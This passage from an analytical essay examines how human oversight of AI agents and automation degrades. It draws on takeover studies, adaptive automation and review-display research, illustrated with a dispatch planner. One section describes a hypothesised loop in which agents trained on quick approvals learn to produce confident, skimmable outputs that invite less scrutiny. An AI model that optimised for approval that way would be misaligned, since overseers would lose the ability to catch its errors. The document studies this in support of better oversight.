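They cite evidence that people often accept wrong suggestions from AI systems, and that some users report boredom and difficulty staying engaged. They also cite an observational study suggesting that doctors who perform colonoscopies may lose skill after working with AI, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. For evidence on developers, they rely partly on interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, including Passi.

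Mitchell and colleagues infer from this that overseeing agents causes the decline, but the evidence is indirect. Writing an essay with a chatbot differs from approving an agent's plans, and interviews at one point in time can't show how a person changes. A direct test would follow people for months and compare those who approve plans with those who do the work themselves.

The argument also combines two kinds of decline, in attention and in skill, that need different evidence. A tired dispatcher may check plans well again after a night's sleep, but one who has forgotten how to schedule vans needs practice. The fall from 17 to 5 percent in Anthropic's study happened within a session, so it supports the claim about attention but not the one about lasting skill.

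Their most original claim is that poor oversight could feed back into the AI systems. Developers commonly train these systems on human feedback and evaluate agents partly by how users respond. Mitchell and colleagues suggest the following sequence:

1. An overseer who is tired or out of the loop approves plans quickly.
2. The developer counts the approvals as evidence of success.
3. Training then favours whatever people approve readily, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.
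4. These outputs give the overseer less reason to look closely, and the quality of approval falls further.

For example, if the maker of the dispatcher's planner trained it on how often dispatchers accept its schedules, the one-line message "all trips within range" could score better than a screen with a warning about van 7, even though the warning is more useful.

Mitchell and colleagues call this a "potential" feedback loop, and they present no case in which approvals of agents' plans have produced it. As support, they cite research showing that people prefer and trust chatbots that agree with them. The loop is plausible wherever developers reward approval without separately checking whether the approved action was right, though some may already make that check.

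They answer three objections. One is that the cognitive effects are modest and people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, which the user has to authorize while a multi-step plan is running. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. The difference between search engines and agents is real, but it shows that overseeing agents is harder, not that people can't learn to do it. Judging by Anthropic's figures, many users have adapted in a less reassuring way, by learning to switch off the requests for approval.

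Mitchell and colleagues partly accept another objection, that better explanations and records of what agents do will solve the problem, and several of their own proposals are tools of this kind. But they point out that an explanation helps only someone with the attention to read it, and that it can be wrong or bias the reader toward the agent's answer. Better software also doesn't shorten a shift or put a more qualified person in charge, so they want employers to act as well, for example by requiring breaks.

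The last objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at making AI systems do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this, that current rules require oversight anyway, and that training on people's preferences is unreliable if those people have stopped checking. The third point depends on their feedback loop, so it is less certain than the others.

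A more modest version of the objection, that automated checks could take over routine approvals without making people unnecessary, is harder to dismiss. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend such checks for properties that don't require judgement. In Anthropic's study, the automated check blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, so as a backup they would have caught about 5 percent of its errors.

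## Taking over when the automation fails

A dispatcher who approves schedules is supposed to stop bad ones and to make the schedules herself if the planner breaks down. Premise 4 implies that she will take over slowly or badly because she hasn't been following the vans.

Taking over requires a different ability from catching a bad plan. A reviewer looks for a fault in a schedule that already exists, and if she rejects it, the vans keep to the old one. To take over, she has to make a schedule and send it out while ten vans keep moving. She may not have to detect the failure, since a planner crash can be obvious.

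### Five steps and a deadline

Suppose the planner crashes and the schedule due at 12:52 does not arrive. The dispatcher has 15 minutes before Van 2 returns to the depot at 1:07 with nothing to do, and two more vans will finish soon after. The table gives invented times, in minutes, for a dispatcher who has only been clicking "accept" and for one who has followed the vans while approving schedules.

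| Step | What she does | Has not followed the vans | Has followed the vans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sees that no schedule has arrived | 2 | 2 |
| Work out the current state | Finds each van's position, parcels and charge, and phones van 7's driver | 8 | 2 |
| Decide | Plans trips for the three vans that will finish first | 6 | 6 |
| Act | Enters the trips and sends them out | 3 | 3 |
| Total before the vans have instructions | | 19 | 13 |
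| Time available | | 15 | 15 |

She then has to stabilise the operation. Seven vans still need new trips, and she will need to correct some of the trips she planned in a hurry, which might take another ten minutes.

Premise 4 is about the time a dispatcher needs to work out the current state. Following the vans shortens that by six minutes, enough to make a late takeover timely. But if a dispatcher who followed the vans has not written a schedule for a year, she might need 12 minutes to decide instead of six. Her takeover would then also take 19 minutes, the same as if she had not followed the vans but had kept her skill. A company that only timed takeovers would see a four-minute delay either way and could not tell whether the dispatcher had lost track of the vans that morning or lost skill at scheduling.

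Engineers of automated cars make a similar calculation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, defines the time a car should allow as the time the driver needs to take over plus a buffer. In ten experiments that recommended a time allowance, takeovers took 2.65 seconds on average and the buffer was 6 seconds. The buffer is longer than the takeover because takeover time ends with the driver's first deliberate steering or braking, and the driver still has to avoid the hazard and settle the car. By that standard, two minutes is a small buffer for a dispatcher who needs 13 minutes to take over.

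### A robot that handles nuclear material

In *Design of Automation for Telerobots* (2000), Kaber, Onal and Endsley simulated a remotely controlled robot that handled nuclear materials, and tested how well operators working at different levels of automation took over when it failed. In normal operation, higher levels of automation improved performance and reduced workload. When the automation failed and operators had to do the work by hand, those who had worked at intermediate levels did better than those who had worked under full automation, and they also had higher situation awareness.

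This fits premise 4 better than the results of Endsley and Kaber's box game, in which some students understood the game well but recovered badly. But a level of automation that keeps people informed usually also gives them more to do, so the operators at intermediate levels may have recovered better because they were in practice. The levels changed awareness and practice together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The pooled results on returning to manual work, which showed modestly worse performance with more automation, have the same weakness.

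### How fast drivers take over

Researchers have studied takeover in cars far more than in any other setting. Merat and Jamson, in *How Do Drivers Behave in a Highly Automated Car?*, compared the same 39 drivers with and without automation in a simulator. With automation, the car steered itself and kept its distance from the car in front. The drivers took their hands off the wheel but were told to keep monitoring. At certain points, the car in front braked harder than the system could handle.

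People braked on average 0.4 seconds after the car in front when driving by hand, and 1.9 seconds after it under automation. At 40 miles an hour, a car covers about 27 metres in the extra 1.5 seconds. Each hazard had come into view about three seconds before the car in front braked, so a driver who was watching the traffic had time to prepare.

Part of the delay arose because drivers under automation had to move a foot to the brake. Many also braked only after the collision alarm sounded, including 37 of the 39 when a vehicle pulled out of a side road. The researchers could not tell whether these drivers had lost track of the traffic or were deliberately waiting for the alarm. Premise 4 explains the delay only if they had lost track.

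Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. They counted the time from the request to take over, or from the appearance of the hazard, to the driver's first steering, braking or button press. It averaged 2.72 seconds, and the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Where experiments compared two conditions directly, some differences were large:

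| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Looking at something else with both hands free | 0.29 seconds longer |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second shorter |
| Receiving a request to take over, compared with none | 0.58 seconds shorter |

Drivers took longer to take control when they had more time to do it, so takeover time doesn't measure ability alone. In one experiment, drivers who saw a 60-second countdown took almost 20 seconds to take control, and they could surely have done it sooner. Zhang and colleagues want future research to separate drivers' ability to take over from their motivation.

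Holding a device delayed drivers more than four times as much as looking at something else with their hands free. Takeover time may therefore mostly measure how soon a hand or foot is free, rather than how well the driver understands the traffic. Someone watching a film with their hands free also knows little about the cars around them, and a driver can touch the brake before understanding the situation.

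Liang and colleagues note that takeover times have a long tail of slow drivers, which averages hide. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in their summer school slides, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that collisions come from the outliers. They add that the 2019 meta-analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators, and only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. Liang and colleagues compared the pooled average with 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers of automated cars, which averaged only 1.14 seconds. The drivers in those cars were probably professional testers who expected trouble, so ordinary owners may not do as well.

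### The time it takes to settle

Schwarz, Brown and colleagues, in *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, measured how long drivers take to recover after they take control from the automation. Twenty people in a high-fidelity simulator answered trivia questions on a tablet while the car drove itself, and took over when prompted. They took control in about four seconds, but their gaze often took more than 20 seconds to return to a normal pattern on the road, and their steering took up to 30 seconds to settle. The researchers concluded that a driver may be in control of the car for 15 to 25 seconds and still be likely to miss a hazard.

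The eye-tracking figure probably overstates the delay. The researchers calculated the share of time a driver had looked at the road over a running 17-second window, and estimated when that share would reach 70 percent. If the window covers the preceding 17 seconds, a driver who looked up from the tablet and kept watching the road would need about 12 seconds to reach 70 percent. The steering result doesn't depend on where people looked, but the sample was small. The researchers did not measure situation awareness or put a second hazard on the road, so nobody knows whether these drivers would have missed one.

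Schwarz and colleagues also saw drivers using up the time they had. Before a motorway exit, the car gave warnings of increasing urgency over 30 seconds. Most drivers took over about 22 seconds in, just after the most urgent warning.

### Looking without expecting

Even a driver who is watching the road may not step in. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had 106 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track. After about half an hour, the car in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the way, which the automation would not avoid. Of 76 drivers, 21, or 28 percent, hit the object while looking at it. Reminders to supervise had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and clear instructions about the limits of the system did not prevent the crashes. The researchers concluded that the drivers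 had not understood that they needed to act. (Some may have decided that a bag was not worth braking for.)

These drivers were wrong about what the car would do next. They did not have to work out the situation again, because the object was in front of them. Premise 4 therefore covers this kind of failure only if understanding includes the machine's behaviour as well as the road. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's study had a similar difficulty when the automation did more than they expected.

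### Where drivers' attention goes

In partial automation, the driving arrangement closest to supervising a planner, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver must supervise it constantly. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants that compared partial automation with manual driving. They excluded studies that looked only at takeovers, so their results show where people's attention is before a failure, not how well they handle one.

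Drivers had about the same mental workload in both modes, but under partial automation they looked away from the road more, a medium-sized difference. They also did more side tasks, such as using a phone, but this result came from three simulator samples. In the real-road samples, the difference was small and not statistically reliable. Vasta and Biondi found signs of unpublished null results for workload and side tasks but not for where drivers looked, so the result on where drivers looked is the most trustworthy of the three.

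An older review, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (2014), covered cars that do more of the driving. De Winter, Happee and colleagues reported that drivers of highly automated cars completed 261 percent as many tasks on an in-car display as people driving by hand. The drivers also rated their workload lower, at an average of 22.7 on a scale of 0 to 100, against 43.5 for manual driving. The difference from Vasta and Biondi's result may come from the more capable automation or from the reliance on drivers' own ratings.

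De Winter and colleagues found that drivers' situation awareness could improve under automation when they were told, or had a reason, to look for objects around them, but got worse when they did something else. This matches the explanation for the conflicting laboratory results on awareness, that automation frees attention and the outcome depends on where people direct it.

### From the car to the dispatch office

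The number of seconds a driver needs to take over does not apply to the dispatch office. A driver can see much of the situation through the windscreen, but the dispatcher's vans are spread across a city, and she may have to phone a van's driver to learn its battery charge. She has little to do physically, whereas a driver has to get hands and feet back to the controls. A delay in dispatch leaves a van standing and costs money, while a car with nobody driving keeps moving towards the obstacle.

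Most of these experiments also began the takeover with a request or an alarm. A crashed planner might give one, but a planner working from an old battery reading will not, so the dispatcher could take hours to notice. Most participants also drove regularly outside the experiments, so the results don't show how a supervisor would cope after a year without doing the job by hand.

A quick first action can be misleading in dispatching too. The dispatcher might send van 2 out again as soon as it returns at 1:07 and still not know where half the other vans are. If the company records only the time of her first instruction, she will seem to have recovered. Some dispatchers will probably also need much longer than average to take over. A company that runs ten drills and finds an average takeover time of 13 minutes could still have one dispatcher in ten who needs 25.

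The finding about expectations applies even more closely. If she believes the planner always reacts when a van stops reporting, she can look at the time of van 7's last reading, understand that it is three hours old, and still wait for the software to deal with it.

### Air France flight 447

Real takeovers rarely follow the five steps in order. Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when its autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic. In its 2012 final report, France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that ice crystals had blocked the airspeed probes, making the displayed speeds unreliable for less than a minute.

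The pilot at the controls took over at once. He raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded, at one point for 54 continuous seconds. The investigators found that the crew never identified the stall or connected the loss of airspeed information with the procedure for it. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

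In terms of the five steps, the crew noticed and acted within seconds but never worked out the state of the aircraft, and their actions made it worse. They had more than four minutes, many times longer than a driver gets, but the extra time did not help because they were acting on a wrong understanding of what was happening, or none.

The BEA did not attribute this to inattention alone. It found that surprise played a major part in the first reaction. The stall warning was also misleading, because it cut out when the measured speed fell very low and could start again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

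The report also found that the two co-pilots had not been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. Because they lacked training, rather than having lost a skill they once had, the accident is weak evidence for long-term skill loss from automation. It is also a single case, and the crew were supervising an autopilot rather than approving plans.

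### Losing the picture and losing the skill

A dispatcher who has lost track of the vans can catch up within minutes by reading the screen and phoning the drivers, but a lost skill can take much longer to rebuild. Premise 4 is about losing track, and skill loss is a separate reason to expect a bad takeover.

Laboratory experiments last hours, so they rarely show skills fading. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) instead tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental work of flying without automation, such as keeping track of position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who reported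 more wandering thoughts while the automation flew tended to do worse on these mental tasks.

This is a bad sign for a dispatcher, whose manual work is almost entirely mental. But the researchers tested the pilots only once and had no earlier scores to compare with, so some of the pilots may never have been good at navigating without a map.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that introduced an AI system to point out possible growths during an examination of the bowel. Doctors then did some examinations with the system and some without. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4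 percent of 795 patients before the system arrived and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards.

This study comes close to a real return to manual work, by 19 experienced doctors with real patients, and a drop of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients. But the study was observational, with different patients before and after, and it had no comparison group of doctors who never received the AI system. The centres also did many more examinations in the later period (1,382, including those with AI, compared with 795), so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired.

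Three months is also a short time for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 examinations to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the system to point something out, and searched less actively when it was off. That change in attention might reverse sooner than a loss of skill. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow doctors with and without the system over the same months, then take it away for long enough to see whether detection recovers.

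## Adaptive automation

The Polish study of colonoscopies suggests that mixing automated and manual work does not guarantee that people keep performing well. Since the 1970s, however, some human-factors researchers have argued that a mixture can help if tasks shift between person and machine at the right moments.

In adaptive automation, the machine decides when to change the division of work between itself and the person during operation, while in adaptable automation the person decides. Both differ from a fixed intermediate level of automation, the older compromise for keeping people involved. Scheduling software that asks a dispatcher to approve every schedule works at a fixed level. It would be adaptive if it sometimes told her to write the schedule herself, and adaptable if she could take over the scheduling or hand it back whenever she liked.

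In *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) use "adaptive" to cover both terms and treat an operator's command as one of the possible triggers for a change.

Adaptive automation usually aims to regulate workload. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes this as keeping a person's workload within a proper range, so the machine takes on more work when the load is high and gives work back when it is low. This fits the evidence that automation helps people's awareness most when they are overloaded.

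### What triggers a change

Researchers have tried five main kinds of trigger. The dispatch examples are invented.

| Trigger | In the dispatch office | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Critical event | Two vans break down at once, and the planner starts sending out schedules without asking | Takes no account of how well she is coping |
| Measured performance | She misses several errors, and the software gives her the next schedule to write | Reacts only after performance has fallen |
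| Physiological signals | Sensors detect signs of overload in her heart rate or brain activity | The signals change quickly, and emotion and talking affect them too |
| Model of the operator | The designers expect anyone's checking to decline after 20 minutes, and the software steps in then | Ignores differences between people |
| Timetable | She writes every tenth schedule | May give her work at a bad moment |

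O'Hara and Higgins don't count a timetable for switching work between the person and the machine as adaptive, because it doesn't respond to anything that happens during the work. But the machine still controls when the switches happen, and much of the evidence comes from experiments that used a timetable.

Critical events can shift work to automation or back to people. In a combat aircraft, the sudden appearance of a hostile plane might trigger automated defensive measures. In General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, operators choose among three levels of automation for power control, but the system returns to manual operation if the reactor shuts down suddenly or something else abnormal happens. This puts people in charge of an unusual situation, but also gives them extra work when Bainbridge thought they were least able to take it on.

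Performance triggers have done well in some laboratory comparisons. In a 2009 experiment by Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, students supervised uncrewed aircraft and ground vehicles. A target-recognition aid came on when they started missing changes on a map. O'Hara and Higgins write that these students noticed more changes and reported less workload than students who had the aid all the time. The two groups' situation awareness did not differ.

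The best way to test physiological triggers is to compare them with the same help given at the wrong times. O'Hara and Higgins describe a tracking experiment in which one group received help when their brain activity indicated rising workload. A second group received help on the same schedule, regardless of their own workload. The first group tracked better and found the work easier, so the timing itself seems to have mattered. Lagu's *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems* compared triggers based on heart rate with those based on performance.

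A drop in performance can call for more help or less, depending on its cause. The 2009 software gave people more help when they did badly, on the assumption that they were overloaded. But a dispatcher may also miss errors because she has too little to do and has stopped looking, in which case more help would probably make things worse. A rule that responds to poor performance therefore needs some evidence of why performance is poor.

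### A control rule, step by step

Suppose the company wants the software to give the scheduling to the dispatcher when her knowledge of the vans slips, but not when she is simply overloaded. A rule could work like this:

1. After she accepts or rejects a schedule, the software hides the screen and asks one question, such as which van has gone longest without reporting its charge.
2. It counts her correct answers over the last six cycles.
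3. If the count is three or lower for two cycles in a row, and no phone calls are waiting, it decides to hand over the scheduling.
4. It announces the change and makes it at the start of the next cycle, never in the middle of one.
5. She schedules the vans that need new trips, while the others keep to the old schedule. The questions continue.
6. When the count is five or higher for two cycles in a row, the software announces that it is taking the scheduling back, and does so at the start of the next cycle.

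The gap between three and five prevents rapid switching. If the software instead handed over the scheduling when the count fell below four and took it back at four, a dispatcher whose count went 3, 4, 3, 4 would gain or lose the work every ten minutes. O'Hara and Higgins warn about this problem with single thresholds, particularly for physiological signals, which can cross a threshold every few seconds. They also pass on a recommendation to wait briefly before switching, to make sure the change in the person's state will last.

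With two thresholds, the count must rise from three to five before the planner resumes. Each new answer replaces an old one, so the count can rise by at most one per cycle. Reaching five takes at least two cycles, and confirming it takes a third, so the dispatcher keeps the scheduling for at least half an hour. By the same arithmetic, the planner keeps it for at least half an hour after taking over.

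The rule can still misjudge a dispatcher. If she knows the answer to 80 percent of the questions, she will, by chance, have a count of three or lower about 10 percent of the time. Requiring two low counts in a row or counting over more cycles would reduce these false alarms, but counting for longer also delays detecting that she has lost track.

### Ten minutes of manual work

The best-known evidence that returning automated tasks to people helps them comes from *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996). Participants did much the same simulated cockpit work as in the 1993 complacency experiment, for three 30-minute sessions, and again had to catch the engine malfunctions that the automation missed.

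One group had to watch the gauges without the automation for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, and then the automation resumed. The researchers called this group model-based because they had predicted that people would be monitoring poorly by then. In a performance-based group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard got the manual period. Control groups kept the automation throughout.

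The rates come from Morrison (1993), *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, a collection of papers from a US Navy research programme. It includes an earlier account of what appears to be the same work, with 18 participants who were not pilots. In the first 40 minutes, all three groups caught about 35 percent of the malfunctions that the automation missed. After the manual period, the two adaptive groups caught about 62 percent on average. In the first ten minutes after the automation came back, they caught about 60 percent, compared with about 30 percent for the control group.

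This is a large gain from ten minutes of work, and experienced pilots also improved after a manual period. But the gain shrank over the following blocks, at about the same rate as detection had declined at the start. In another experiment, the researchers gave people a second manual period 20 minutes after the first ended, and detection stayed above its original level.

The two adaptive groups improved about equally, but the experiment could hardly have shown a benefit from measuring people's performance over following a timetable. The standard was 57 percent, and people were averaging 35 percent, so most of the performance-based group probably fell short and got the same treatment as the model-based group.

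It is also unclear why the manual period helped. People may have understood the engine better after watching it themselves, or the ten minutes may have reminded them how often malfunctions occur. The change of activity might also have been enough to make them more alert. A group that took a ten-minute break, or did some other task by hand, would have helped separate these explanations.

Few researchers have followed this up. In 2020, O'Hara and Higgins wrote that it was the only study they had found that tested whether adaptive automation helps people deal with automation failures. *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance* describes a later experiment with 60 participants, on old and new versions of the simulation software. All participants had a manual period, so there was no comparison group with uninterrupted automation.

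### How much help, and for how long

Adaptive systems differ in how much the machine does when it helps and in how long it helps. *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance* (Kaber and Endsley, 2004) reports an experiment that varied both. Participants controlled a changing process while doing a secondary monitoring task. The automation helped with the main task at a low, intermediate or high level for 20, 40 or 60 percent of the time, and participants worked manually for the rest. The experiment compared these combinations with fully manual and fully automated control.

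The level of automation mainly affected performance and situation awareness on the main task. Low-level automation produced the best performance. Intermediate levels produced higher situation awareness, but not better performance or lower workload. The share of time the automation was on mainly affected how hard people found the main task and how well they did the secondary one. When the automation was on 60 percent of the time, people had more attention left for monitoring.

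Low-level automation gave the best main-task performance, but not when it was on for 60 percent of the time, the share that helped most with the secondary task. For the dispatcher, this suggests that longer periods of automated scheduling would give her more time for phone calls without necessarily improving her knowledge of the vans, which may depend more on her role while the planner is working.

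Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 experiments published since 2000 that compared adaptive or adaptable automation with a fixed level of automation or with manual work. Measured by Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages in units of their standard deviation, the improvements were about 0.35 for task performance, 0.30 for safety and failure management, and 0.50 for workload. These are small to medium effects by the usual conventions, and the lower limits of the first two are close to zero, at 0.10 and 0.05.

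It is hard to tell from these figures how well people recover when automation fails, because the safety category combines their responses to failures with situation awareness scores. The comparisons also include manual work, which favours the adaptive systems, since any working automation might beat no automation. O'Hara and Higgins raise the same objection to several individual experiments. Only two of Johnson's studies tested skills by having people do the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed support, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive support.

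### Who decides when the work changes hands

Adaptive automation can surprise operators when it reassigns tasks. O'Hara and Higgins cite research showing that operators monitor changes of automation mode poorly and often don't know that one has happened. Suppose the software hands scheduling to the dispatcher at 12:52 while she is on the phone, and she misses the announcement. She thinks the planner is still scheduling, so when van 2 returns at 1:07, it has no trip assigned, even though every part of the system has worked as designed.

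Switching itself can also harm performance. Di Nocera, Camilli and Terenzi (2007) had people play Tetris with and without a projection of where each block would land. According to O'Hara and Higgins, switching the projection on or off disrupted the mental rotation that the game requires. In another experiment they reviewed, switching harmed performance when people were already busy, which is when an adaptive system meant to relieve overload would switch. Slower changes may do less harm. In one of the Navy studies, 24 people alternated between ten-minute blocks of manual and automated work, and their manual performance did not suffer when they returned to it.

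People may also object to a machine controlling when they can make decisions. Itoh and Inagaki (2014) tested systems that warned drivers about a collision, stiffened the steering wheel, or overrode the driver and steered the car to safety. O'Hara and Higgins report that overriding worked best, but drivers rated it lower than the gentler systems. A dispatcher could have good reason to object if the software takes back the scheduling just after a driver has told her privately that he feels ill, because it will send him on another long trip unless she can refuse or override it.

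Letting the operator delegate work avoids much of this. She knows who is in charge because she gave the order, and she can choose a convenient moment. Hilburn, Molloy and colleagues compared the two arrangements in a study that Morrison includes. In some sessions, participants could hand a tracking task to the automation for two minutes whenever they liked. In others, the computer switched the task at the times another participant had chosen, so the number and timing of switches were the same in both conditions. Performance fell slightly in both, but less when participants controlled the switching, and it was worse when there were more switches.

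These results were preliminary, and the comparison is a little unfair to adaptive automation. A computer that copies someone else's choices uses no information about the person it is helping, so a well-chosen trigger might have done better. Kidwell and colleagues (2012) instead adjusted the level of automation to the measured performance of people supervising several vehicles. According to O'Hara and Higgins, these people performed better and felt more confident when they chose the level themselves, but their workload was also higher.

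Delegating adds to people's workload because they have to notice that they need help, decide what to hand over and give the command, often while busy with everything else. In a small experiment that Morrison also includes, Harris, Hancock and Arthur let people automate a tracking task whenever they wanted. As people tired, their average error in managing fuel more than doubled, from 522 to 1,178 gallons, while the average time they used the automation fell from 280 to 168 seconds. The people with the largest errors in the later period rarely used it.

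Delegation has a different weakness when the operator is complacent. A dispatcher who has stopped checking probably thinks all is well, so she has no reason to take back the scheduling. Claude Code's users can already choose how much to delegate, and many choose to have the agent ask them less often.

The person and the machine can also share the decision to change the level of automation. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* describes systems in which either can suggest a change and the other approves it. O'Hara and Higgins report an experiment with a simulated robot arm in which either the operator or a drop in performance could change the level, and operators could override the machine's changes. This arrangement generally gave better performance and lower workload than the alternatives, and people preferred it. In the dispatch office, the software might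 display the message, "You haven't written a schedule for 90 minutes. Take the next one?" This is management by consent again, and after enough suggestions the dispatcher may dismiss them as automatically as she accepts schedules.

### Writing every tenth schedule

Under plan approval, the dispatcher could write the schedule herself in every tenth cycle and approve the planner's in the other nine. To write one, she would have to look up each van's position and charge, which would give her a chance to notice that van 7 last reported at 9:40. She would also practise writing schedules, which she needs to do when the planner crashes.

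A ten-minute cycle is too short for writing a full schedule, though. In the example of the planner crash, a dispatcher who had followed the vans needed 11 minutes to check their state and schedule the three most urgent, and about ten more for the rest. Each turn would therefore take about two cycles. An eight-hour shift has 48 cycles, so she would have four turns and spend about 84 minutes on them.

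If the planner's schedules save two minutes of driving per cycle compared with hers, as in the earlier example, scheduling eight cycles herself adds only 16 minutes of driving per shift. An undetected planner failure lost 298 minutes in that example, so her turns would save as much time as they add if they prevented one such loss about every 19 shifts. This leaves out her own time, which the company might value more than the driving.

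The 1996 experiment supports the idea but not this timetable. The benefits faded within the session, and the follow-up that sustained them left only 20 minutes between manual periods. If she writes every tenth schedule, well over an hour will pass between turns, and most of the benefit will be gone by then if it fades as quickly as it did in the simulator. To match the simulator's spacing, she would have to write every third schedule, which she cannot do if each one takes 21 minutes. She could write a smaller part of the schedule more often, such as the trips for two vans, but she might then learn little about the other eight.

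The skills also differ. Participants in 1996 spent their manual period spotting faults on the same gauges they were later tested on, whereas the dispatcher would practise writing schedules and then have to find errors in someone else's. Some of the benefit may carry over, as it did for Kessel and Wickens's trained controllers, but none of these experiments tested whether people reject more bad plans after alternating between writing plans and approving them.

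The company could instead give her the scheduling whenever her checks slip, using a rule like the one above. This would spare a careful dispatcher the extra work, but the evidence for performance triggers is weaker. Johnson found that they produced the smallest and least consistent gains, while triggers based on the operator's state produced the largest. Sauer and colleagues, whose experiments Johnson cites, found that performance triggers sometimes increased fatigue and anxiety. A dispatcher may feel that the software is punishing her for a wrong answer.

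The company would also need a good measure of her checking, which her approval speed and a log of the pages she opened don't provide. Questions about the vans measure her knowledge more directly, but they take time and teach her what the software will ask. She could learn to look up the oldest battery reading before every question and still miss a closed bridge.

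## Displays, procedures and practice that help reviewers

A designer could blame these failures on badly designed reviews rather than on having a person approve plans. The dispatcher accepted van 7's trip on a screen that left out the age of the van's battery reading. She saw the planner's schedule before she had thought about the vans, she rarely met a bad schedule, and nobody had trained her to expect one. A company could change all of this and still have her approve plans.

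### Showing what the plan assumes

A schedule is easier to check if the facts it depends on appear beside it. For van 7's trip, the screen could show the charge the planner assumes (60 percent, read at 9:40), why the planner picked this van, and how uncertain the charge is. If the van has stood still since 9:40, it still has 60 percent, but if it has been climbing hills, it has about 24 percent. From a displayed range of 24 to 60 percent, a reviewer can see that a trip needing 40 percent might fail.

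Putting these facts on the same line as the trip also makes checking easier, which affects how much people check. In the life-support experiment in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, readings stayed hidden until a student clicked on them. Students made 97.6 percent of the necessary checks when two readings were enough to test the aid's diagnosis, 93.1 percent when they needed three or four, and 91.1 percent when they also had to try something on the system. These differences are small, but the researchers had told the students to check, and effort may matter more to a dispatcher who also has phones to answer.

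More information can also make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of an AI agent that uses a web browser. The agent already showed its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. In the first study, 12 employees of a technology firm gave it several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant believed the agent's log, which recorded three items in a shopping cart, when the cart held two.

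The researchers then tried three ways of summarising what the agent had done. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a summary built around the task's specification. People who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying the agent had approached the task reasonably, and displays that emphasised the overall process made this worse.

For the last study, the researchers built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, much like the display proposed for van 7. The twelve people who used it found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers did not consider meaningful, though a useful gain is still possible given so few participants. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right.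 Faster reviews would help a dispatcher who has 48 of them in a shift, but the extra confidence is a serious drawback, because a reviewer who feels sure has little reason to phone a driver.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) suggests that detailed logs help so little partly because they list the agent's actions in order and leave users to work out how each one relates to what they asked for. The paper recommends showing that relation directly. In the dispatch office, the display could include a line such as "Pharmacy: promised by 1:00, now planned for 1:05", which the dispatcher could judge without reading ten routes.

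### Judging before seeing the plan

Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the machine's proposal. This guards against anchoring, the tendency to agree more readily with a proposal when one sees it before forming a view. Anchoring may have affected the pilots in Layton, Smith and McCoy's flight-planning study.

In the life-support experiment, if the 42 students with an aid had first diagnosed the critical fault by hand, and had done as well as the group without one, about 39 would have had the right answer when the aid showed the wrong one. Some would still have deferred to the aid, so 39 is an upper estimate of how many would have kept the right answer. Every student would also have had to do the work that the aid was meant to save.

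A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can continue. According to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Buçinca and colleagues found that such steps reduced people's reliance on wrong AI suggestions more than explanations did. But people tended to find the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

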